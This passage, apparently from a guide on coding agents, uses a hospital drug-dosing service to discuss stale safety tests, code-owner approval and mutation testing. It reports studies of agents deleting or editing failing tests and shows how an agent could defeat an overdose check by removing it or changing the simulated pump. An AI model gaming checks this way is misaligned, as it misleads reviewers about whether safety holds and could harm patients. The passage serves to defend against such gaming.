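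Today's leading models would probably do better because they are much more capable and can read far more of a repository, but they still could not confirm the assumption about the pump from the code. A model given the retry code might correctly conclude that the code follows the dosing decision without ever seeing the urgent-dose button. This kind of review is useful for finding violations that nobody anticipated, but the hospital shouldn't treat a report of compliance as proof.

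### Checks that outlive their reasons

Unlike an outdated comment, which an agent can ignore, an outdated test blocks the agent's work. Suppose the hospital replaces all its pumps with ones that discard duplicates, and an agent correctly removes the delay. The late-acknowledgement test then fails because the simulated pump still behaves like the old model. The agent reads a warning about an overdose and restores the unnecessary delay.

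A test can also become outdated without failing. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark of how agents update tests, calls a test stale if it still passes but no longer meaningfully checks the changed behaviour. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents in that benchmark did worst on stale tests because they relied on failures to find what needed attention. The dosing test would become stale in a similar way if the hospital bought the 300-second pump.

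The usual remedy is to give each check an owner, a stated assumption and a condition for removal, as in the first three lines of the dosing test. With that information, the agent could have looked for evidence that every pump discards duplicates and then asked the pump safety team to retire the test. Nobody appears to have measured whether this practice leads teams to retire checks at the right time. The closest evidence is Chakrabarti's experiment, which involved writing instructions and quick feedback.

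### Agents that can edit the checks

An agent that can edit the tests can remove the constraint, for example by deleting the late-acknowledgement test or making the simulated pump reply after five seconds. *Fixed or Deleted?* cites earlier reports of agents deleting or editing failing tests, and in its own experiment, the projects' rule files were read-only.

This behaviour may not be common in merged pull requests. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 of them from 391 Java repositories. Within the same repository, and adjusting for the size of the change, pull requests involving an agent had 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying an existing test and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting one. But reviewers may have rejected the worst cases before merging, and the counts of modified tests include both weakened tests and correctly updated ones.

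A team can require separate approval for the files that contain constraints. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists who is responsible for which files. For the dosing service it could contain:

```
/tests/safety/      @hospital/pump-safety
/docs/decisions/    @hospital/pump-safety
/pump_driver/       @hospital/pump-safety
/.github/           @hospital/pump-safety
```

The simulated pump should be in the first folder with the test, since changing either can defeat the check. The last line protects the settings that determine which tests run automatically, as well as the CODEOWNERS file itself, which GitHub's *About code owners* recommends protecting. GitHub uses the version of CODEOWNERS from the branch receiving the changes, so an agent cannot bypass the rule by editing the file in the same pull request.

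By default, GitHub only requests a review from the owners. An administrator has to turn on a separate setting to require the owners' approval, and approval from any one of them is then enough. The agent's account should therefore not belong to the pump safety team.

Few projects use this feature. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found a CODEOWNERS file in 6.75% of the 10,000 most-starred repositories. Of the 645 valid files, only 16 had a rule specifically for the CODEOWNERS file, although 410 had a rule for all files, which would normally include it. Listed owners reviewed, approved or merged only 19% of all the pull requests analysed. That figure includes pull requests that touched no owned file, and the study did not record whether approval was compulsory. Its data end in October 2024, so it also provides little evidence about agents.

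The hospital can be sure without a trial that GitHub will block a merge that lacks a required approval. It can be less sure that the approver will make the right decision, and there seems to be no direct evidence on how often approvers catch an agent weakening a safety test. The approver should be more likely to decide correctly if the test names the hazard and the decision record explains it.

Lopopolo's team did the opposite. Its agents wrote the tests and the custom rules, people did not have to review pull requests, and agents often merged their own work. Lopopolo argues that corrections take little effort when agents work so fast, while waiting for a person slows the work down a lot. This is reasonable for an internal product whose mistakes the team can undo, but the hospital cannot undo an overdose. The hospital could still let agents merge most changes and require a person's approval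 only for the few folders that matter to safety.

### Confidence from passing checks

Once a safety test exists, people may stop looking for dangers it does not cover. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 agent-written performance fixes that projects had merged, and found that 14 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. Some of those changes may have been harmless, but the existing tests could not have shown whether they were.

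Sometimes tests reveal a flaw only much later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent's change to a Python program that passed the tests for its own task and for the next one. In a later, unrelated task, 8 of 10 tests failed because the agent had fixed only the symptom the first tests checked and had not defined some names that later code needed.

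A test may also be unable to fail. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) describes test suites that substitute a stand-in for the module they are supposed to test, and tests that run code without checking the result.

A simple way to check a test is to break the protection it covers on purpose. If the team deletes the 240-second refusal in a temporary copy and the late-acknowledgement test still passes, the test isn't checking the refusal. Mutation testing automates this by making many small changes to a program and checking whether any test fails. *All Smoke, No Alarm* cites evidence that feedback from mutation testing improves the tests that models write, though this required carefully prepared prompts.

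But deleting the refusal shows only that the test can detect that deletion. Teams can also list what a test leaves out, as *Lore* proposes with its "Not-tested" label, but no trial supports this convention either.
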